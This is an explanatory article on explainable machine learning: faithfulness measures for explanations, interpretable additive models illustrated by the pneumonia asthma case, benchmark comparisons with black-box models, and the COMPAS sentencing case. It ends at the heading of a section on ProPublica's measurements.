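# Explainability methods for machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning in high-stakes decisions

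## What it means to explain a model, and how faithfulness is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. A machine learning model turns an input, such as a patient's test results or a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score or a decision, using a procedure whose details are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices use such models, and the people there may want to know why one patient got a high score, or whether a model depends on something it should not. They cannot tell this from accuracy figures. In 2017, for example, an image classifier was found to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures.

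Programs were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. MYCIN, an early-1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that led to a diagnosis. A model that learns from data often has no such rules to list.

### Neural networks, tree ensembles and policies

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and deep learning uses networks with many layers. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the right answers. Anyone with the model file can read every weight, but there may be millions or billions of them, and the effect of one input passes through every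 layer and depends on the values of the other inputs.

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions (is the patient over 65? is the blood pressure below 90?) that ends in a prediction. Small trees are among the most readable models. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data, while a boosted ensemble trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In an ensemble of hundreds of trees, age may appear in most of them, with different cut-offs and after different earlier questions, so no single part of the model shows how age affects the prediction.

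Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. At each step the system observes a state (the current situation), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number scoring the result. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy computed by a neural network is as hard to interpret as any other network. Explaining a policy is also difficult because the reasons for an action often lie in the future. A learned driving policy, for example, may brake now because of a bend three seconds ahead. A list of the inputs that influenced the braking leaves out the later states and rewards that made braking the better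 action.

A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a short formula can therefore be a black box if a company refuses to publish it.

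### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One approach is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can read it to see how it reaches its predictions. Examples include small decision trees, short rule lists and point scores. The alternative is to keep the complex model and apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation.

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one output, often relative to a reference input called the baseline. A saliency map does the same for images by marking the parts that mattered most. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output.

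Researchers have long disagreed about whether it is better to use a readable model or to explain a complex one with post-hoc methods. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the patterns in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. A simple model can be described accurately, but its predictions may be less accurate. Post-hoc methods don't change the model's predictions, but their explanations may be inaccurate. Murdoch and colleagues therefore recommend readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post-hoc methods where it is not.

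Rudin thinks that choosing an interpretable model often doesn't reduce accuracy, at least for tables of meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms came within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from using the results to find and correct faults in the data. This is one researcher's experience, though it comes from several fields. Rudin also grants that deep learning brought major gains for images.

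Rudin's other argument concerns fidelity, or how often a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. A surrogate that always matched would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Even perfect fidelity would not show that the surrogate uses the same variables as the black box, since a correlated variable can produce the same outputs. The argument applies most strongly to surrogates that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with 2,000 more in income, this application would have passed", can be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once.

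Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that even the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs verifying like any other. Their example is attention, a set of weights that many language-processing networks compute to control how much each word contributes at an intermediate step. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

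### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation concerns one output, for example why the model flagged a particular patient. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that age, blood pressure and cholesterol are its strongest predictors of heart disease. Neither can replace the other, because cholesterol may rank third overall but play no part in a given patient's score.

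The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility causes the most trouble. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes it is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

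People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by inspection. If they understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a tool that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because the highlights look sensible exactly when the output is correct, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. So a trial showing that doctors perform better with explanations is evidence that the explanations are useful, but it does not establish whether they are faithful.

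### Who wants an explanation, and which methods are in use

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audience for explanations into four groups. Developers need technical detail to find and fix faults. Professional users such as doctors and bankers know their own field but usually not machine learning, and want help with the decision in front of them. Auditors and compliance officers check whether a model is fair and robust and follows the rules. The people affected, such as patients and loan applicants, want to understand a decision, contest it or learn what they could change.

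In this scheme, global methods mostly serve developers and auditors, while local ones serve professional users and the people affected. Dhar and colleagues match counterfactuals to every group except developers, and match feature attributions based on gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each input) to developers and auditors. The scheme comes from earlier literature and design reasoning rather than trials, and one person can hold several roles, but it shows why a single explanation rarely serves everybody. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026) repeats a common criticism that mainstream tools are designed as if the user were an idealised technical peer. *GFGE* (2026) adds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets its audience's needs.

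For what researchers actually use, medicine offers a recent count. In April 2026 Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, reviewed 36 studies from 2020 to 2025, covering imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. Three methods dominate, and many studies combined two or more:

- SHAP, in 21 studies, splits an output among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff.
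- Grad-CAM, in about 12, uses gradients inside an image network to draw a heat map over the picture.
- LIME, in about 11, makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on them and fits a simple surrogate that holds only near that case.

The choice of explanation method depends mostly on the type of data. Imaging studies tend to use Grad-CAM, while studies of test results, questionnaires and sensor readings tend to use SHAP, often alongside LIME. Some researchers applied SHAP even to models that were already interpretable.

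Only five studies mentioned some evaluation of their explanations or feedback from clinicians, and none of them carried out a formal clinician evaluation or a systematic test of faithfulness. No study in the review reported validating its model on outside data. The sample is small, and the reviewers took only the first 20 Google Scholar results per query, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The lack of testing is harder to attribute to sampling because it appears in all three areas.

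### Three measures of faithfulness

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input, running the model again, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They do this because they cannot look up the model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced a measure for feature attributions called infidelity. Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, let φ be the list of attributions, one per input variable, and let I be a random change that the tester subtracts from x. Then

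infidelity(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

The term I·φ multiplies each variable's change by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output that the explanation predicts. The term f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. The measure is the squared difference between the two, averaged over many random changes (the E). A lower score is better, and zero means that every predicted drop matched the actual one.

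The formula does not specify which changes to try, and different choices make different explanation methods optimal. Yeh and colleagues proved that for vanishingly small changes to one variable at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. For deleting one variable at a time, it is the attribution obtained by blanking out each variable in turn. For a certain weighting over groups of variables, it is the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based.

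The same paper also measures sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is identical for every input has zero sensitivity, the best possible score, so low sensitivity alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

The other two measures apply to explanations that name a set of important inputs, R, without giving them numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer:

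sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(R alone)

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for the full input. Sufficiency is how much that probability falls when only R remains, so a low score is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when R is removed, so a high score is good. Both can be negative, since deleting text sometimes raises the probability. For attributions, testers usually take the highest-scoring inputs as R.

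The same explanation can get the best possible score on one measure and the worst on another. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 if sign A or sign B is present and 0.1 if neither is. The patient has both signs, and the explanation is "A". Keeping only A leaves the output at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the best possible score for this model. Removing A leaves B, which also gives 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0 too, which here is the worst possible score. The table adds two other explanations and gives infidelity for two ways of changing the input.

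| Explanation (attributions to A and B) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Infidelity, removing A or B at random (low is good) | Infidelity, removing both at once (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A" (0.8 and 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| "A and B" (0.4 and 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| "Neither" (0 and 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The third row follows from the test, although it looks absurd. Removing either sign alone changes nothing, so an explanation that credits neither sign predicts those results perfectly. A doctor understands the model if they read the explanation "A" as "A is enough for a high score", but not if they read it as "without A the score would fall".

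### When the measures disagree

Such reversals also occur with real models. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients scored slightly better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but slightly worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). LIME scored best on both measures. Attention agreed best with the passages people had marked, but that agreement measures plausibility.

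Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs, where all four are present and the score is 20. They compare three attributions that differ in their two highest-ranked inputs.

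| Two highest-ranked inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure picks a different winner. The model is not a strange one, either: adding an input never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they test different claims. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so measuring it requires a definite claim to test. A bare list of important inputs can be read as making at least two claims, that the output depends on these inputs and that these inputs are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. The general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which claim to test, so the choice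 has to be justified by the explanation's purpose, which includes what it is about, what rules govern it and whom it should help. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, and find that the setting supports some choices and leaves others open.

This seems right for the two-sign patient, where both doctors could be looking at the same word. It does require whoever runs the evaluation to state the purpose of a score, since an auditor can learn little from the score otherwise. The argument covers only attributions and lists of inputs, tested by changing the input, so it does not settle how to judge claims about a network's internal workings.

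Even a measure that suits the purpose may give untrustworthy scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how to inflate them. Documents with words missing look different from ordinary ones, so a wrapper around the model can detect them and change the output only for those. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen ones from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's accuracy score on ordinary documents. A company could do this to pass an audit. Models that haven't been manipulated have a milder version of the problem, because their outputs on text with missing words may be weak evidence of how they handle complete text.

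Faithfulness scores can also change for reasons unrelated to what an auditor cares about, such as fairness. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) retrained a language model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with a penalty meant to weaken stereotyped associations. Over five training runs, neither fairness nor classification performance changed, but the sufficiency of the SHAP explanations got worse every time. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

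Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that the true importance of each input is usually unknown in the settings where people use post-hoc methods, so practitioners have little basis for choosing between two methods that disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They advise against a yes-or-no verdict because any explanation simpler than its model loses information, so there will always be an input where it fails.

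## Pneumonia risk: a model whose every term can be read

An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, so no information is lost in explaining it. The best-known medical example predicts which pneumonia patients will die. Its history goes back to the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide whom to admit. The idea was to admit high-risk patients and let low-risk patients recover at home, which costs less and is safer for them.

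### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

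The project never used the networks on patients because of a rule that a less accurate program had learned from the same kind of data. That program's rules were readable, and this one predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients pay attention to their breathing and seek care early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes directly to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on such records correctly gives asthma patients low risk scores, but if a hospital sent patients with low scores home, those with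 asthma would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by retraining without the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, may also get aggressive care, so a network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single negative weight that they could change by hand.

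Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a newer kind of readable model. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, with 46 inputs for each. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana believes the old network had also learned the chest pain effect, but nobody thought to check for it because the rule program had produced no rule about it.

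### Generalized additive models

The newer model is a generalized additive model (GAM), a form that statisticians introduced in the 1980s. For a yes-or-no outcome with k inputs, it is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. β₀ is a constant. Each x is one input, and each f is a shape function, which converts that input into points to add or subtract. When the model predicts a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, the left-hand side can be the predicted quantity itself.

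Logistic regression is a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line, so each extra year of age must add the same number of points. The pneumonia model doesn't have this restriction. Its age function can be read from a graph. It stays flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at around 70, climbs to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then levels off.

In a plain GAM, the effect of one input cannot depend on another. Caruana and colleagues therefore used a GA²M, which adds pairwise terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which a reader can view as a heat map. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs. The training procedure ranked these pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain and kept ten, for a total of 56 terms. One of the ten combines age and cancer, and it shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer but is highest for the youngest among cancer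 patients.

The procedure also shifts every term so that it averages zero over the training patients. A positive value then means a higher risk than average, and deleting a term does not raise or lower the predictions overall. The asthma term is a graph with two points, and the point for "yes" is lower than the point for "no". A doctor scrolling through the 56 graphs would see this without having suspected a problem with the asthma term.

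### Working out one prediction

A patient's risk is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum of the terms. The table shows this calculation for an 86-year-old with asthma. The baseline (about 10%) and the value for age match the pneumonia model, and the other values are made up for illustration.

| | As learned | Asthma term set to zero | Asthma term redrawn as a risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline β₀ | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
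| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Asthma | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| All other terms | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Total | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Predicted risk of death | 15% | 20% | 25% |

The points add up in log-odds, not in percentages. A term of −0.3 multiplies every patient's odds of dying by 0.74, which lowers one patient's risk from 50% to 43% but another's from 2% to only 1.5%. Some terms in the real model are much larger. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7.

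### Training an explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used open-source version of this kind of model, and *InterpretML*, the 2019 paper on Microsoft's software package of that name, *InterpretML* (2019), presents it as a readable alternative to random forests and boosted trees. Amsterdam's welfare office later tried one out for fraud screening. An EBM builds its shape functions from many small decision trees, as the 2015 pneumonia model did. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the procedure:

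1. The program sorts the values of each numerical input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of patients. Every shape function starts at zero in every bin.
2. It computes a residual for each patient, which is the part of the outcome that the model does not yet predict. For a yes-or-no outcome this is the actual result (1 or 0) minus the current predicted probability.
3. It fits a small tree to the residuals using only the first input, say age. It multiplies the tree's output by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds the result to the age function.
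4. It recomputes the residuals and does the same for the second input, then the third, until every input has had a turn. This completes one round.
5. It starts again with the first input and continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Suppose 11% of all patients die, but 21% of those over 85 do. The model starts by predicting 11% for everyone, so the average residual among patients over 85 is 0.10. If the first tree separates this group from the rest, it raises the age function for them by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. The final curve is the sum of many such steps.

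Because each tree uses one input, all the trees for age combine into a single table with one value per bin. The model then predicts by looking up one value per term and adding them. The trees of an ordinary boosted ensemble don't combine this way, because each can use several inputs.

The small steps matter when inputs are correlated. Older patients tend to have more diseases, so if the program fitted age completely before turning to the number of diseases, the term for age would include the effects of both. Alternating between inputs in tiny steps divides the effect between the two terms, and the order of the inputs hardly matters.

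After fitting the single-input functions, the program looks for pairs of inputs that reduce the remaining error and fits a table for each of the best pairs. It also trains several copies of the model on different subsamples of the data and averages their shape functions (Liyanage and Thayasivam, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, 2025). In the pneumonia model, the error bars on each graph show the spread across 100 such copies. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) recommends trees with three leaves and up to 5,000 training rounds, stopping early once the error on held-out data stops falling.

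### Repairing the asthma term

The simplest repair is to set the asthma term to zero. Doctors can also change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both changes take effect immediately and don't affect the other terms.

However, neither repair produces a correct estimate. The hospital needs to know how likely an asthma patient is to die if sent home, and the records contain little evidence of this because most such patients received intensive treatment. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although the doctors consider it dangerous, and setting it to +0.3 relies on somebody's judgement. The readable form lets people see that a term is wrong and replace it, but they have to get the new value from another source.

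Caruana warns that deleting the asthma input and retraining does not solve the problem. Other inputs, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, can pick up part of the same pattern, which is then harder to find. Caruana advises keeping the variable, letting the model learn from it, and editing the term afterwards. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggests adding the missing information instead, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. After retraining, the new input would probably absorb the effect of good care, and asthma by itself would raise the predicted risk. This seems the best repair in principle, but it depends on someone having recorded the information.

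Editing a model's terms may also remove only part of a pattern. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack from their answers to a US health survey. With one cut-off for everyone, the share of heart attacks it detected was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Setting every term that involved sex to zero still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs accounted for much of the difference. Also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked equally well with XGBoost, a black-box boosted ensemble, so reducing this gap did not require a readable model.

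Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on how the model is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to forecast deaths among patients who will receive the usual care. For this purpose the low score is correct, and changing it would make the forecasts worse.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care, so a model that gives asthma patients low risk scores ranks them well. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC slightly. With a neural network, a researcher who already suspected asthma could have switched that input on and off and watched the output, but patterns that nobody suspected, such as the one for chest pain, would have stayed hidden.

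Post-hoc methods can now scan all the inputs of a black box, but their results are estimates. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two of these methods on their EBM, whose most important inputs can be calculated exactly. They compared each method's ranking with the exact one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. A general-purpose version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and found only about six of the ten most important inputs. This is evidence that a readable model gives more exact answers, but an imperfect ranking of a black box's inputs might still have led someone to the asthma effect.

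### The cost in accuracy

On the pneumonia data, the readable models were the most accurate of those tested in 2015. The GA²M had an AUC of 0.858 and the plain GAM 0.854, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a neural network, but Caruana judges the GA²M to be as accurate as the best networks of the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a task on which the GA²M and boosted trees performed almost equally well (0.7833 and 0.7835).

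Two datasets are too few to settle a general question, and several larger comparisons appeared in 2026. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine interpretable methods for regression (predicting a quantity) on 137 real datasets and seven for classification (predicting a category) on 79. EBMs ranked first in both. Their lead was clear in regression, although symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close enough that a pairwise test found no significant difference. In classification the lead was small and most methods' results overlapped. The study included no black-box models, so it can help someone choose among readable models but does not estimate how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using one instead of a black box.

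*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) did include the black boxes XGBoost and LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, in its comparison on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The study tuned each method's settings on data separate from the data used for the final scores. RuleFit, in the last row, extracts short rules from a tree ensemble and adds them up with weights.

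| Method | Mean AUC, all 40 datasets | 24 real datasets | 16 synthetic datasets | Average number of parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 131 |

The EBM's overall lead comes from the synthetic datasets, which Krishnamoorthy built to test how methods handle interactions. Many of these interactions are between two inputs, which suits a model with pairwise terms. On the real datasets, LightGBM was ahead by 0.0014. I would call this a tie, since each method's scores varied far more than that between datasets.

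The heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues was much larger, with 442,067 survey respondents and ten models. Two of the models were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables. They take a new table's training cases as input instead of being trained on them separately. The researchers decided in advance to treat AUC differences of up to 0.005 as negligible. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost (a third boosted-tree program) and 0.8440 for TabICL, the better foundation model. The EBM was within this margin of every competitor. It also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

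That is a weaker test of the EBM than it looks, because logistic regression, a linear model, scored 0.8405. This is within 0.004 of the best score, so the data contain little that a more complex model could exploit. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Adding an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan raised every model's score by about 0.05, to about 0.89. People often get the diagnosis or the scan because of a heart attack, so the researchers left both out of the main comparison.

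### Where parity fails

*TabArena* (2025) reports less favourable results for EBMs. This public benchmark ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, the rating system used in chess. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM scored about the same, at 1202 and 1206. Tuning each method and combining several of its tuned versions raised the EBM to 1292 and LightGBM to 1532. With that 240-point lead, LightGBM would beat the EBM in about four comparisons out of five.

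However, Elo counts wins, many of which may be narrow. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to an error of 0.08 on this scale, so reducing the error by a few per cent raises the AUC by only a few thousandths. An EBM usually loses to a carefully tuned ensemble, but often by little, so the TabArena ranking is compatible with Krishnamoorthy's near-tie.

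The black boxes have also improved since then. On the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which uses the same 51 datasets, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular had an Elo of 1957 and TabPFN-3.5 had 1859, while tuned and combined LightGBM had 1411. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a slower version of that model came first on both the classification and regression datasets. The heart-attack study used older foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN v2, so its finding of parity may not hold for the current ones. EBMs were already behind LightGBM in 2025, and the gap between EBMs and the best available model has probably grown.

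The comparisons by Krishnamoorthy and by Bin Tareaf and colleagues covered only yes-or-no outcomes, so their findings may not hold for regression. Billa and colleagues found much larger differences between methods in regression, and EBMs did worse on datasets with many inputs. Nori and colleagues used four classification and four regression datasets, and LightGBM beat the ordinary EBM in more than half of their experiments. EBMs may lose because a model with only pairwise terms cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once, such as a drug that harms only elderly patients with kidney failure.

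The additive form fails more completely for images and text. A given pixel may show fur in one picture and sky in the next, so there is no stable pattern for that pixel's shape function to fit. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it. Murdoch and colleagues name image analysis as a setting where complex models generally predict better. The pneumonia data avoided this difficulty because someone had already interpreted the X-rays, which takes a trained eye or a complex model, and recorded them as findings such as "lung collapse: yes".

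### Misreading a readable model

An EBM's graphs show exactly how it computes its predictions, but people can still draw wrong conclusions from them, for example when inputs are correlated. The hospital readmission model has separate terms for a patient's inpatient visits over the last 3 months, the last 6 months, the last 12 months and all time. For one high-risk patient, these contributed 0.21, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31 points. Someone who looked at only one of the graphs would think that frequent admissions matter moderately, but together the four terms add 1.1 points, which triples the odds of readmission. Retraining the model without one of these inputs would also change the graphs for the others, even though the patients were the same.

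The readmission model is also hard to read because it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by their contribution for each patient, and report that often fewer than 100 are relevant to any one person. This helps explain individual predictions, but it is much less useful for checking the whole model for another asthma problem, which could be in a term that affects few patients. Krishnamoorthy's EBMs had about as many parts as LightGBM, and the methods with around 130 parts had AUCs 0.007 to 0.014 lower than the EBM's. That loss may be acceptable in some applications, and the short rule lists used to predict reoffending are even smaller. Weld adds that even a small model is unreadable to people who don't know what its inputs mean.

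The graphs also reflect how hospitals record data. In the pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero, which means nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supports that part of the graph. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, have a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

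A shape function does not establish causes, though it is easy to read it that way. The age graph has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might be due to retirement and a change of insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also list other possibilities, including chance patterns in the training data and correlation with an unmeasured variable. They think the drop after 100 is probably not real, because the data include very few patients over 95 and the error bars are wide. Weld proposed instead that patients who reach 100 might get more aggressive care, which would also fit the curve.

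A pattern in such a graph can suggest a cause, but confirming that cause requires other evidence, ideally from an experiment. For asthma, the direct experiment would be to send some patients home at random and count the deaths, which no hospital could ethically do.

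## Repeat-offence prediction: short rules against a proprietary score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. It is a black box because the company that sells it, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret, whereas the neural networks in the pneumonia project were black boxes because people could not follow their arithmetic. The score draws on 137 questions. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, some of the answers come from defendants and the rest from criminal records. Experts designed the formula by hand instead of training it on data, and Rudin concludes from the documentation that people could understand it if the company published it.

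A COMPAS report rates three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Probation and parole departments first used such tools to plan supervision and treatment. Judges later began to use them in sentencing. Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

### What a defendant may check

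Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

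Loomis appealed, partly because he could not test the accuracy of a score with a secret formula. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same report as the sentencing judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could therefore have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other facts made the score misleading. The judge also said he would have given the same sentence without the score.

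So a defendant may check the formula's inputs but not how it uses them. Loomis could have disputed the number of arrests without learning how much that number affected his score. Even the role of sex was unclear. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court did not establish which account was true, but it approved the use of sex, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate.

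The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports to judges must warn that the company has kept the weighting secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest they overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help anyone find an error in a particular score. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) adds that the developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

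### What ProPublica measured

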